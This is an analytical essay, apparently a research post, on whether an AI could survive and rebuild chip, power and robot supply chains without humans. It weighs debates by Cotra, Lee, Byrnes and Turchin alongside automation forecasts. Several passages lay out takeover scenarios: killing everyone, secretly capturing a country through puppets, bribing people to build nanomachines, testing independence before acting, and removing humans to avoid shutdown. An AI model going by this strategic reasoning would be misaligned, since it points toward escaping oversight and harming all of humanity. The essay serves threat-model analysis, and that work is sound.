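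Chipmakers still had ways to cope. SK hynix said it had enough helium in stock and had found other suppliers, and TSMC expected no notable impact. Small also points out that chipmakers can outbid other users when helium is scarce. By mid-July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

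The new arrangement also had weak points. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). By the end of the month, Wang (2026) had warned in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* about relying too heavily on the United States. It isn't clear how much output the fabs lost in the meantime.

Both cases suggest that the chip industry is tougher than you would guess from a list of its sole suppliers. But that toughness came from people, who repaired the plant at Spruce Pine, filled helium tanks in America and sailed them to Asia. An AI could find a new supplier and negotiate a price by itself. If everyone were dead, though, there would be no suppliers, and the AI would need its own machines to get the helium out of the ground.

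### Could anyone restart the fabs from the manuals?

Even with all the materials, someone has to know how to run the machines. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that every worker in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the fabs.

His reason is tacit knowledge, which Heninger also stressed. He says thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid one problem. Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy supports his claim. When Intel builds a new fab, its engineers reproduce an existing one down to details such as the length of pipes, because they can't be sure which differences would spoil the chips.

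Cotra gives two answers in Cotra and Lee. The first is that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because automating it is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying a task and receiving a score. The second is that AI systems may become able to learn well enough not to need that training. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

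Lee doubts the profit is as large as it looks. He expects most routine work in fabs to be automated already, so replacing the remaining staff would save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more fabs, since TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects the main obstacle may be moving Taiwanese expertise to America. If he is right, companies would have a strong reason to record that expertise and train AI on it, which partly supports Cotra's argument.

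Learning by trial and error would be slow even for a very capable AI. A wafer takes about three months to process from start to finish, so an AI that waited for finished chips before each new attempt would get about four attempts a year. It could learn much faster by testing single steps, which take hours or days, and by running many experiments in parallel. But it would need working machines and a supply of materials the whole time, and in Lee's scenario nobody is left who knows how to maintain the machines.

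Fabs in new countries give some idea of how fast companies can transfer this knowledge. In 2020, TSMC announced a fab in Arizona and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began in late 2024. That October, the head of TSMC's American business said the share of usable chips in early runs was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Japan went more smoothly. Construction started in 2022 and production at the end of 2024.

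TSMC moved its chipmaking knowledge to Arizona in a few years, but it did so by sending people who already had that knowledge and by bringing hundreds of new Arizona engineers to Taiwan for training. Its success is little evidence of what would happen if all the experts were gone.

ASML's experience with its older machines is closer to Lee's scenario, though on a far smaller scale. The company introduced the PAS 5500 lithography system in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still running. ASML began to lose knowledge of how they worked as the engineers who understood them retired. About ten years ago, it started a programme to keep the machines running until at least 2035. Its staff have had to recover documentation, reverse-engineer old parts, and redesign electronics that nobody makes any more.

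This example shows that even the manufacturer's records were incomplete, as Lee would expect, and that capable people can recover lost knowledge by studying the machines, as Cotra expects an AI to do. But ASML had thousands of other engineers to call on and suppliers who were still in business, and these machines are much simpler than the ones that make AI chips.

### Could an AI list everything it depends on?

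Tacit knowledge is one reason to think that an AI's picture of its own supply chain would have gaps. apxhard goes further and claims that no real complex system could ever fully map its dependencies. On this view, an AI knows that the present arrangement keeps it alive but can never be sure that a changed one would, and the more powerful the AI, the more easily it could kill itself by accident. Neyer's essays rely only on the milder claim that an AI's map of its dependencies will contain mistakes.

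Nobody has a full map of the chip supply chain today. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* is subtitled "Working towards identifying dependencies and vulnerabilities". The production database behind the OECD's *The chip landscape* covers only the fabs that process wafers, though the OECD may add packaging and equipment later. Jacobs reports in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* that South Korea began reviewing 14 chip materials and types of equipment only after the helium from Qatar stopped. One of the materials was bromine, and 90% of South Korea's bromine imports came from Israel, which was also involved in the war.

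Some of this ignorance exists because companies keep their supplier lists secret and governments have to ask for them. An AI that could read the companies' records would know much more than the OECD does, but it would still miss anything the companies had never written down.

The bigger weakness in apxhard's argument is that the chip industry runs without a complete list of its dependencies. Each company watches its own suppliers, keeps some stock and deals with problems as they come up. ASML, for example, began preparing in early 2024 for possible Chinese restrictions on rare-earth elements, which go into the magnets in its machines. China introduced new restrictions in 2025, and ASML has seen no material effect on its customers. An AI that had machines to do the physical work could get by in the same way. It would need to notice each shortage and fix it before its stocks ran out, which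 is much easier than listing every dependency in advance.

An AI could also look for gaps on purpose, as software companies sometimes do when they switch off their own servers to find out what breaks. It could cut a group of factories off from human help while people were still alive and see what ran short. A year-long test would probably not reveal a dependence on a part that fails every 15 years, so apxhard is right that the risk would never fall to zero. An AI with plenty of time would therefore have good reason to run such tests for years before it did anything drastic.

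But leaving things as they are would also be risky for the AI. People might fight a war over Taiwan or decide to switch the AI off, and the AI can't fully map human society any more than it can map the chip industry. Incomplete knowledge makes it dangerous either to keep people or to get rid of them, and apxhard doesn't show that keeping them is always safer.

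## If everyone died, could an AI rebuild from what was left?

An AI that killed everyone would only need its hardware to last until it had built an economy that could supply replacements, and that economy could be much smaller than today's. This is the strongest technical objection to the dependence argument. Steven Byrnes, who has defended it in several discussions on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that today's chips need an enormous industry and disputes only that the AI would run out of working hardware before it could make its own. He has a good case that an AI could survive on salvage for decades if it started with enough robots and solar power. But nobody knows whether it could learn to make good chips before the old ones failed.

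### Two robots and a solar panel

Byrnes asks his readers to imagine that all humans drop dead at once. One AI is left, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel, and it controls two robots remotely. Byrnes thinks it could go on like this:

1. The robots find another chip and another panel, and the AI starts a second copy of itself. Byrnes expects them to find decent GPUs in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres.
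2. The robots build more robots out of car parts and other scrap. Two become four, and four become eight.
3. When one robot breaks, another repairs it.
4. The growing population of AIs and robots works out how to make new chips. Byrnes grants that this would take a long while, but says the AI "has all the time in the world".

The supply of solar panels would not limit the AI. By the end of 2024 the world had about two terawatts of solar capacity, equal to roughly five billion 400-watt panels. At nine panels per chip, they could power more than 500 million chips like the H100.

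Byrnes points to robots that students have built for about $20,000. They have no fingers, but they can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person operates them remotely. This suggests that a crude body can do a lot if something intelligent controls it. It is weaker evidence that such a body could build another one, because building a robot takes much finer work than cooking.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI would need much more than this. He says it can't rule a world without humans unless it has robotic infrastructure that works without them. In his scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets, builds a robot industry there, and then attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. Turchin expects that the industry would have to grow to about the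 size of the world economy. He thinks building it might take around a year, with chip fabs as the main difficulty. He doesn't explain this estimate, which looks optimistic given that TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four years.

Byrnes's AI has no enemies left, whereas Turchin's has to build its industry while other countries can still bomb it. Byrnes's AI could also manage with far less than a world economy, because most of today's economy goes to feeding, housing, treating and entertaining people. If Byrnes is right, an AI could have almost no industry of its own on the day everyone died and still count as self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

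### Which objections survive the solar panel?

In the longest of these discussions, another commenter told Byrnes that the power stations would break down and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. That is a fair estimate for most grids, but Byrnes had included the solar panel so that his AI wouldn't need a grid. He thought a resourceful electrical engineer could run a home solar system off the grid using car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels, and that his AI could therefore do it too.

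The commenter replied that he had missed the assumption about solar power. Given that assumption, he agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "albeit painfully and slowly".

The power objection still applies to an AI that runs only in grid-powered data centres. It would need to prepare at least one site in advance that doesn't depend on the grid, and have robots there. It would also need its own radio links to the robots, because most mobile networks would fail within hours or days of the grid failing.

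The AI could rebuild slowly only if its salvaged chips lasted long enough. Earlier in the discussion, the same commenter had guessed that AIs without modern civilisation would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have too little computing power and people had already used up the most accessible resources. If he were right about the time, Byrnes's AI would probably not survive, since its chips may last for decades but are unlikely to last for 300 years.

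The commenter gives no calculation for his range, though, and his point about resources is weak. Abandoned cities would be full of refined steel, copper and aluminium, even though rich ores are harder to find than they once were.

#### Would the robots wear out?

Another commenter on Turchin's post thought that a lone robot and its solar panels would wear out long before the AI could manufacture new chips or panels. The robot's gears, cables, batteries and joints would wear out much sooner than the panels.

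Whether the robots die out depends on R, the average number of working robots each one builds before it fails. If a robot lasts two years and needs six months to build another, R is 4 and the population grows quickly. If it needs three years, R is about 0.7 and the population shrinks, however many robots there were at the start.

An AI with only two robots would also need luck, because one fire or flood could destroy both. Byrnes agrees that a single robot wouldn't get much done. A commenter pointed out that one factory might contain a thousand robots, which would be a much safer start. However, many factory robots are bolted to the floor and can do only a few tasks.

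#### Would each robot be worse than the last?

One of Byrnes's critics suspected that an improvised robot would be less reliable and less dexterous than the one that built it. If so, even a fast-growing population could eventually die out. Suppose R, the average number of robots each robot builds, starts at 4 and falls by a fifth with each generation. It drops to 3.2, then 2.6, and by the eighth generation it is about 0.8, so those robots no longer replace themselves.

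This is a version of an old argument that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, calls this "necessary degeneracy". Its proponents say that an assembly line can build a car, but no number of cars can build an assembly line.

Von Neumann had already described a machine that avoids part of the problem. It floats in a sea of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, tests it, throws it back if it's the wrong one, and repeats this until it has built a copy of itself. It then copies the tape separately, so the design doesn't get worse from one generation to the next.

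An AI's software would have the same advantage, so only the robots' bodies could deteriorate, and even that isn't inevitable. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the roboticist Charles Rosen, who pointed out that early lathes made parts for better lathes, which made parts for even better ones. Craftsmen also learned to make flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy, by rubbing three metal plates against each other in pairs until all three were flat. An AI would begin with factory-made bearings, motors and measuring tools. The risk of decline is greatest in the early generations, before the robots have a proper workshop.

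#### How many chips would the AI need?

Byrnes's story depends on one chip being able to run an AI that thinks as well as a brilliant human. He acknowledges that some people expect that controlling each robot in real time would take 10,000 high-quality GPUs. In that case, 100 million salvaged GPUs could run only 10,000 robots. The first robot alone would need about 90,000 solar panels, so the AI would have to start with a large, intact solar-powered data centre.

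Byrnes doubts the requirement will be that high, and another commenter thought the computer in a self-driving car would be about enough to run a robot. Cao and colleagues ran a language model on only 16 old GPUs, but that model couldn't organise the rebuilding of an industry. The first AI that could might be far larger.

The solar-panel assumption weakens this reply to Byrnes less than it weakens the others, because every extra chip needs more panels, cooling and repairs. The reply matters most for early AIs. If later systems do the same work with less computing, they would need less equipment to start rebuilding.

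### Does chipmaking have to be so complicated?

Step 4 of Byrnes's story is the hardest, because the AI eventually has to make chips. Byrnes thinks a minimal supply chain would be far simpler than the present one. Companies have spent decades making huge numbers of chips as cheaply as possible and have had little reason to keep the supply chain simple.

His example is electron-beam lithography. An EUV machine prints a pattern on a wafer using a mask, which is a master copy of the pattern. An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly with a thin beam of electrons. Byrnes says it has better resolution than EUV and is "a zillion times easier to build", but is very slow. Human companies would never fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines to make up for their low speed, but an AI with no competitors might.

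Engineers agree with him about the trade-off. According to *E-BLOW* (2014), an electron beam needs no mask and can focus to a width of nanometres, but low throughput has remained its key limitation through decades of development. *A comparative study of resists and lithographic tools* (2017) found that, measured by the dose needed to expose a pattern, electron beams were more than 10,000 times less efficient than a laboratory method that uses EUV light.

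Maskless lithography is too slow to be useful at its finest resolution. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) reports that throughput falls steeply as the detail gets finer, to about one square micrometre an hour for details smaller than ten nanometres. At that rate, drawing a single layer of a chip the size of an H100, about 8.1 square centimetres, would take more than 90,000 years.

Coarser patterns are much faster. Ignoring the time the machine spends moving and aligning the wafer, one layer takes

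t = D × A ÷ I

where D is the electric charge that each square centimetre of the light-sensitive coating needs, A is the area and I is the beam current. Take 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of one nanoampere, which are plausible round numbers for fairly fine patterns. A layer of the H100-sized chip then takes about nine days. If 20 layers need this treatment, one machine can make about two chips a year.

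An AI that needed 4,000 new chips a year to maintain its 100,000 GPUs would need about 2,000 machines to make them. If half the chips were faulty, it would need 4,000 machines, and making the memory as well could push the total into the tens of thousands. A coating that needed ten times the charge would multiply that total by ten. Building so many machines would be an enormous project for a few robots, but the number is probably still smaller than the millions Byrnes imagines, because the AI would only be replacing its own failed chips, not supplying the world.

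Drawing with many beams at once would help. *Analysis of Lithography Based Approaches In development of Semi Conductors* (2015) says that nobody had yet demonstrated this in practice. Since then, the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication has sold machines with more than 250,000 beams, which chipmakers use to produce masks. But those machines are far harder to build than a single-beam one, so they lack some of the simplicity that made the method attractive.

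Byrnes is probably right that a single-beam machine is much easier to build than an EUV machine. Many universities have one, and researchers can convert an ordinary electron microscope into one. Drawing the pattern with an electron beam would remove the need for EUV machines and masks, but the AI would still need most of the rest of the supply chain, including pure silicon, light-sensitive coatings, reactive gases, and machines to etch the wafer and deposit new layers on it.

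The AI could simplify further by making worse chips. In 2021 a student named Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment and wafers and chemicals that other people had made. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. Matching the H100's transistor count would take about 67,000 486s, and they would be slower and use much more power.

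Crude chips would therefore be a poor replacement for the GPUs the AI runs on, but they could still control motors, batteries and machine tools. The AI could then save its salvaged GPUs for thinking, which would give it more time to work towards better chips.

### How much could the robots make for themselves?

Engineers who study self-copying factories use the word "closure" for the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information. The factory has to shape all the materials it needs, generate enough power in the right form, and control every step of the work. It also has to make enough parts fast enough, which for Byrnes's AI means before the old ones wear out.

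The 1980 NASA study applied this idea to a factory on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land there and spread outwards. Robots would dig up lunar soil and melt some of it into paving, while other machines extracted metals, made parts and assembled them under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary assumed that the factory could make 100 tons of its own components in a year.

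The study proposed to get there in stages. Robots would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made units such as circuit boards and robot joints, then from smaller components such as motors and gears. Finally, they would build the machines that make those components. Byrnes's AI would follow much the same order, but would start with salvage instead of ready-made units.

#### A worked example

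Partial closure can make a stock of salvage go a long way. Suppose the AI has S kilograms of usable salvaged parts, each robot weighs m kilograms, and the robots can make a share c of each new robot from raw materials. The number of robots it can build is

N = S ÷ (m × (1 − c))

Suppose an AI has 100 tonnes of salvaged parts and each robot weighs 100 kilograms. If the robots are made entirely from salvage, it can build 1,000. If it can make 90% of each robot's mass itself (90% closure), each robot uses only 10 kilograms of salvage, so it can build 10,000. With 99% closure, it can build 100,000.

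These are the most robots the AI can ever build, and robots wear out. If it keeps 1,000 working and each lasts five years, it must replace 200 a year. Its supply then lasts 50 years at 90% closure and 500 years at 99%, provided the salvaged parts don't decay in storage. If half the salvaged parts in each worn-out robot can be used again, both times double.

The real stock of salvage would be much larger than 100 tonnes. The world has more than a billion cars, and a modern one contains dozens of small electric motors and often a thousand or more chips. Rubber, lubricants, batteries and some capacitors would deteriorate, so the AI would have to learn to replace them within years or decades. Metal parts in dry buildings would last much longer.

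#### The last few per cent

Closure by weight can be misleading because the lightest parts are often the hardest to make. A robot could be 99% home-made by weight and contain no home-made chips. If every robot needs one chip that the AI can't make, and the AI has 5,000 of them, it can build at most 5,000 robots, however much steel it has.

Space engineers faced the same problem. According to Freitas and Merkle, several early studies found that manufacturing systems in space could make 90–96% of what they needed. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", named after the vitamins that people have to get from food. Chips were at the top of the list. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine might weigh 35,000 times as much as one of its chips, so it makes sense to send chips rather than the machine.

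The same reasoning favours salvage at first. Chips are very hard to make, but they are light enough for a robot to carry thousands of them. After a catastrophe, though, no shipments would arrive, so the AI would eventually have to make chips itself. It would then need something close to full closure, which is the ability to make every part and every tool that makes the parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls closure the most critical issue for self-replication.

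Freitas and Zachary explain when that list of tools comes to an end. Suppose that making each kind of part calls for k new kinds of part, on average, in the machines that make it. Those parts need machines too, so a factory that starts with P kinds of part needs

P × (1 + k + k² + …) = P ÷ (1 − k)

kinds in total. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends. If P is 1,000 and k is 0.9, the factory needs 10,000 kinds, and if k is 0.99 it needs 100,000. Today's economy makes all its own machines, so the list must end somewhere, but Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. Neither Byrnes nor his critics offer an estimate.

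Some evidence suggests that a simple design would help a great deal. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get all the elements in one kilogram of itself. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, while their simplified design, which used 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms.

In both cases, the factory could get over 90% of its material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so nearly all the effort went into the last few per cent. This supports Byrnes's claim that cost-driven human industry is more complicated than it has to be. But the calculation covers only raw elements, and an AI with every element it needed could still be unable to make a chip.

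Nobody has built a self-copying factory. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that people could develop a self-copying machine in a decade or so. Freitas and Merkle recount that NASA chose not to fund the plan that came out of the summer study. The lack of a working factory therefore doesn't prove that the idea fails, but it does mean that nobody has tested the optimistic estimates.

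### Molecular nanotechnology and engineered biology

Some writers think an AI could avoid all this with molecular nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle compare the chipmaking machine with a microscopic robot arm designed, but never built, by Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous. The chipmaking machine would take about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. The arm would contain about four million atoms and place a million atoms a second, so it would handle its own weight in four seconds. An industry of such arms could fit in a small space and would need no mines on other continents.

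Yudkowsky relies on something like this. He thinks a "moderately smart intelligence" could not rebuild a collapsed world economy with existing robots, but says one well-directed algae cell could. When another commenter pressed him, he added that he would expect a superintelligence to manage it with existing robots too. So he and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much intelligence rebuilding takes. Byrnes's AI is only as clever as a brilliant human, but it could have millions of copies working together. That might be enough, although more copies can't speed up an experiment if each step takes weeks.

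*One does not simply replace the humans* discusses an example from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* of how an AI might get started. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins and ships them back. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that can build more advanced machines. Turchin estimates that making the DNA would take a few weeks and the first round of copying a few days. People would have little chance to notice, and the AI would no longer need them by the time it attacked.

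Some people doubt that anyone could build Drexler's kind of machine. One commenter in the discussion with Byrnes recalled that attempts to place single atoms had been stuck at error rates above 80% since the 1990s. Drexler's arm has four million atoms, and an even chance of building it without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in six million. A practical design might tolerate or correct some errors, but current error rates would still be far too high. The commenter also cited the book *Soft Machines*, which argues that rigid machinery is the wrong approach at this scale. Molecules in water constantly jostle each other, and living cells use that motion to assemble themselves.

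The objection is much weaker against engineered biology, because living cells already copy themselves from simple materials. However, they don't make anything like a GPU. Byrnes argues that since brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers in vats, with robots tending them and plants as raw material. Turchin says an AI's computations cannot move into a biological substrate, but he gives no reason. Byrnes's argument shows only that biological computers are possible. It doesn't show that an AI could transfer itself to one, or how long it would take to learn to grow one.

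The commenter who conceded the point about solar power is mainly concerned about time. He doesn't rule out advanced nanotechnology, but he expects it to need at least a year of real-world experiments. Laboratory experiments are slow, cost money and often give unclear results, whereas game-playing AIs could play millions of practice games at almost no cost and got a clear result from each. While people are alive, a year of such work gives them a chance to notice and intervene.

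Once everyone is dead, an extra year matters much less, as long as the AI's chips keep working. But an AI that planned to invent nanotechnology after killing everyone would need machines to run the laboratory and a steady supply of power, so it would first need Byrnes's robots and solar panels.

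## How soon could machines do the work, and how would we know?

The dependence argument works only while AI can't replace human industry, and estimates of how long that will last vary widely. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. In 2026 robots still do very little of the physical work behind AI, which fits Lee's view better than Cotra's. But once robots are good enough for ordinary jobs, factories could probably build them faster than Lee expects.

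### Capable software and working machines

A self-sufficient AI needs machines already in place, as well as software that could run them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines AI systems that could build and repair power stations, but people still do that work. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not be able to make enough robots in time to save the grid. She adds that they might find a creative way out, and Byrnes's salvage plan would be one.

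Cotra expects companies to let AI do this work soon after it becomes able to. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the business.

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she describes three milestones for any industry:

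- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines could still produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** the industry would produce more if the people left.

No major industry has reached adequacy, the point at which machines could keep it running without people. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero.

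The dependence argument starts to weaken once machines can do the work well enough to keep the AI running, long before people become useless. An AI industry that lost 95% of its output when people died could still survive if the other 5% covered its replacement parts. An AI that only maintained its existing hardware would need very few new chips.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years and supremacy about three years later. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, automating chips, power and mining would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough robots. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends on software improving greatly first.

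### Why Lee expects it to take longer

Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. Cotra thinks it might arrive within five years.

Lee bases his forecast on his reporting about robots. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repair work and thin profits. Self-driving cars were also slow to arrive. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

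He expects the same with humanoid robots. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

#### Brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what human touch detects, so they can't collect the data to train robots on it. Others reply that robots could use different senses, just as self-driving cars add radar and laser scanners to their cameras.

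Byrnes mentions student-built robots that can cook when a person operates them, which suggests that software is the main problem. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives older examples. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

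This evidence supports Cotra on dexterity. It doesn't show that robots could maintain themselves, because these machines all had people nearby to repair them.

#### Repairs

Lee doubts that a robot will sell if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades.

Robots might be able to repair each other without spending much of their time on it. If each robot develops a fault after a week of running (168 hours) and another robot needs eight hours to fix it, repairs take up about 5% of the robots' working time (8 ÷ 168).

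Spare parts would be a bigger problem. A hundred million robots that each had one fault a week would have 5.2 billion faults a year. If one fault in a hundred required a new precision reducer, the gearing that lets a small motor move a heavy limb, the robots would need 52 million reducers a year. The world makes about 17 million, according to figures in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Lee is right that durability matters, and it matters more as the number of robots grows.

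#### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. A simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the boxes. The remaining human work would be spread across the world. If the AI industry needed something from a mine in Chile, a person would have to be there to do whatever the machines couldn't.

Binder thinks this would hardly slow economic growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects that machines could probably do the last task by then.

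But an economy can grow very fast and still depend on people. If everyone died while humans were still doing 5% of tasks, those tasks would stop, and so would everything that relied on them. Binder's reply therefore doesn't answer Lee's point about self-sufficiency.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of material. She expects robots to learn the harder physical jobs in the same way. Collier asked why anyone would bother to automate the thousands of obscure suppliers behind a chip. Cotra's answer is that nobody would need to train a separate AI for each supplier if one system could learn almost any manual job. Her forecast depends heavily on such robots, because without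 them Lee's last 1% could take decades to automate.

### What humanoid robots do now

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, but estimates of its size differ. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 that year.

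Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, in An ninh Thủ đô, reports the low figure from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which counted 5,100 in the first half of 2025. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports a similar number. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) attributes the high figure, which covers China alone, to the head of a Chinese industry body.

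Few of these robots do useful work. The IFR's secretary general says many of the 2025 buyers were research institutions, or companies using the robots to collect training data. Even carmakers, who are early adopters, are testing only a handful or a few dozen in their plants. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most humanoids are still in labs and showrooms.

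Cotra said in the debate that thousands of humanoid robots exist but aren't very useful yet. The sales figures support her claim, but we can't tell from them whether the problem is the robots' software or their hardware.

### Data centres, fabs and power stations

The work done in an AI's own data centers is a more direct test. Recalling his work at Google, Neyer has said that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is very hard. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, says Meta has been testing two double-armed robots on cabling in Iowa since June 2025. Meta is also testing machines that restart servers and re-seat components.

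The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots have grayscale cameras, so they can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling for NVIDIA's GB300 systems. One robotics executive told WIRED that the field has had many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

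A Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. But Meta's robots still need people to open doors and guide them between buildings, according to tbreak, a technology site. This is a good example of Lee's last 1%, because a task that is trivial for a technician can stop a robot completely. A company could solve this particular problem by installing automatic doors once it had enough robots to justify them.

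Other data centres use robots mainly as guards. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, describes four-legged machines that patrol some of the biggest American sites.

People still do most of the maintenance in chip factories. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* summarises a study of preventive maintenance, which means inspecting, cleaning and replacing parts before they fail. More than 97% of the logistics for these parts isn't designed for robots. Each manufacturer also builds its equipment and records its data differently.

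The study included a summer 2025 survey of 79 representatives of companies such as Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automating this maintenance to take 8.23 years, and about half said ten, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. Counting from the survey date, the average points to late 2033.

Some of the same companies have set much earlier targets. SK hynix wants an autonomous fab by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. Samsung wants fully unmanned fabs by the same year, according to Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*. A fab could run without people on a normal day and still need them whenever a machine broke down, so the targets and the survey may both be right.

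The survey is barely consistent with Cotra's ten-year forecast, because half the respondents expected automating maintenance in just one industry to take until 2035. That estimate may be too pessimistic, though. SEMI says the obstacle is a lack of common standards rather than a lack of technology, and standards matter most for robots that can handle only one shape of box or one kind of door. A robot that could work with parts packed for people would need them much less.

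Day-to-day control of power stations is much closer to full automation than repair is. Some wind and solar farms run with no staff on site, but crews still have to visit to replace a gearbox or an inverter. Although drones inspect power lines and turbine blades, linemen still climb poles after a storm. Large steam and gas plants also need periodic overhauls, in which teams take the turbines apart.

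### How quickly could robot production grow?

Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière calculate that at this rate manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031, but they don't trust the trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They think four-legged robots are a better guide, with about 81,000 made in 2025 and production doubling every ten months.

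Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of reducers would limit production most, because current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

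If production then doubled every year, starting from two million a year, the total number of robots would pass 100 million in early 2036. Starting from ten million, it would pass that mark around the end of 2033. These estimates ignore robots that wear out. Cotra's ten years end in 2036, so manufacturing alone doesn't rule out her forecast, provided that useful robots arrive within the next few years.

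The number of robots an AI would need also affects the forecast less than you might expect. If output doubles every year, reaching 100 million robots takes less than seven years longer than reaching one million. The date when robots become useful could easily move the forecast by more than that.

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year if it reinvested everything it made. With construction delays included, doubling would take well under two years. He starts with US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In the model, he replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow.

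An economy that could build its own workers could grow much faster than today's. Extra factories today would have no workers to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder still expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time.

These figures are estimates of how fast growth could be once AI can do all the necessary work. They don't predict when that will happen, because Binder starts by assuming AI has this ability. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, but Lee doubts this.

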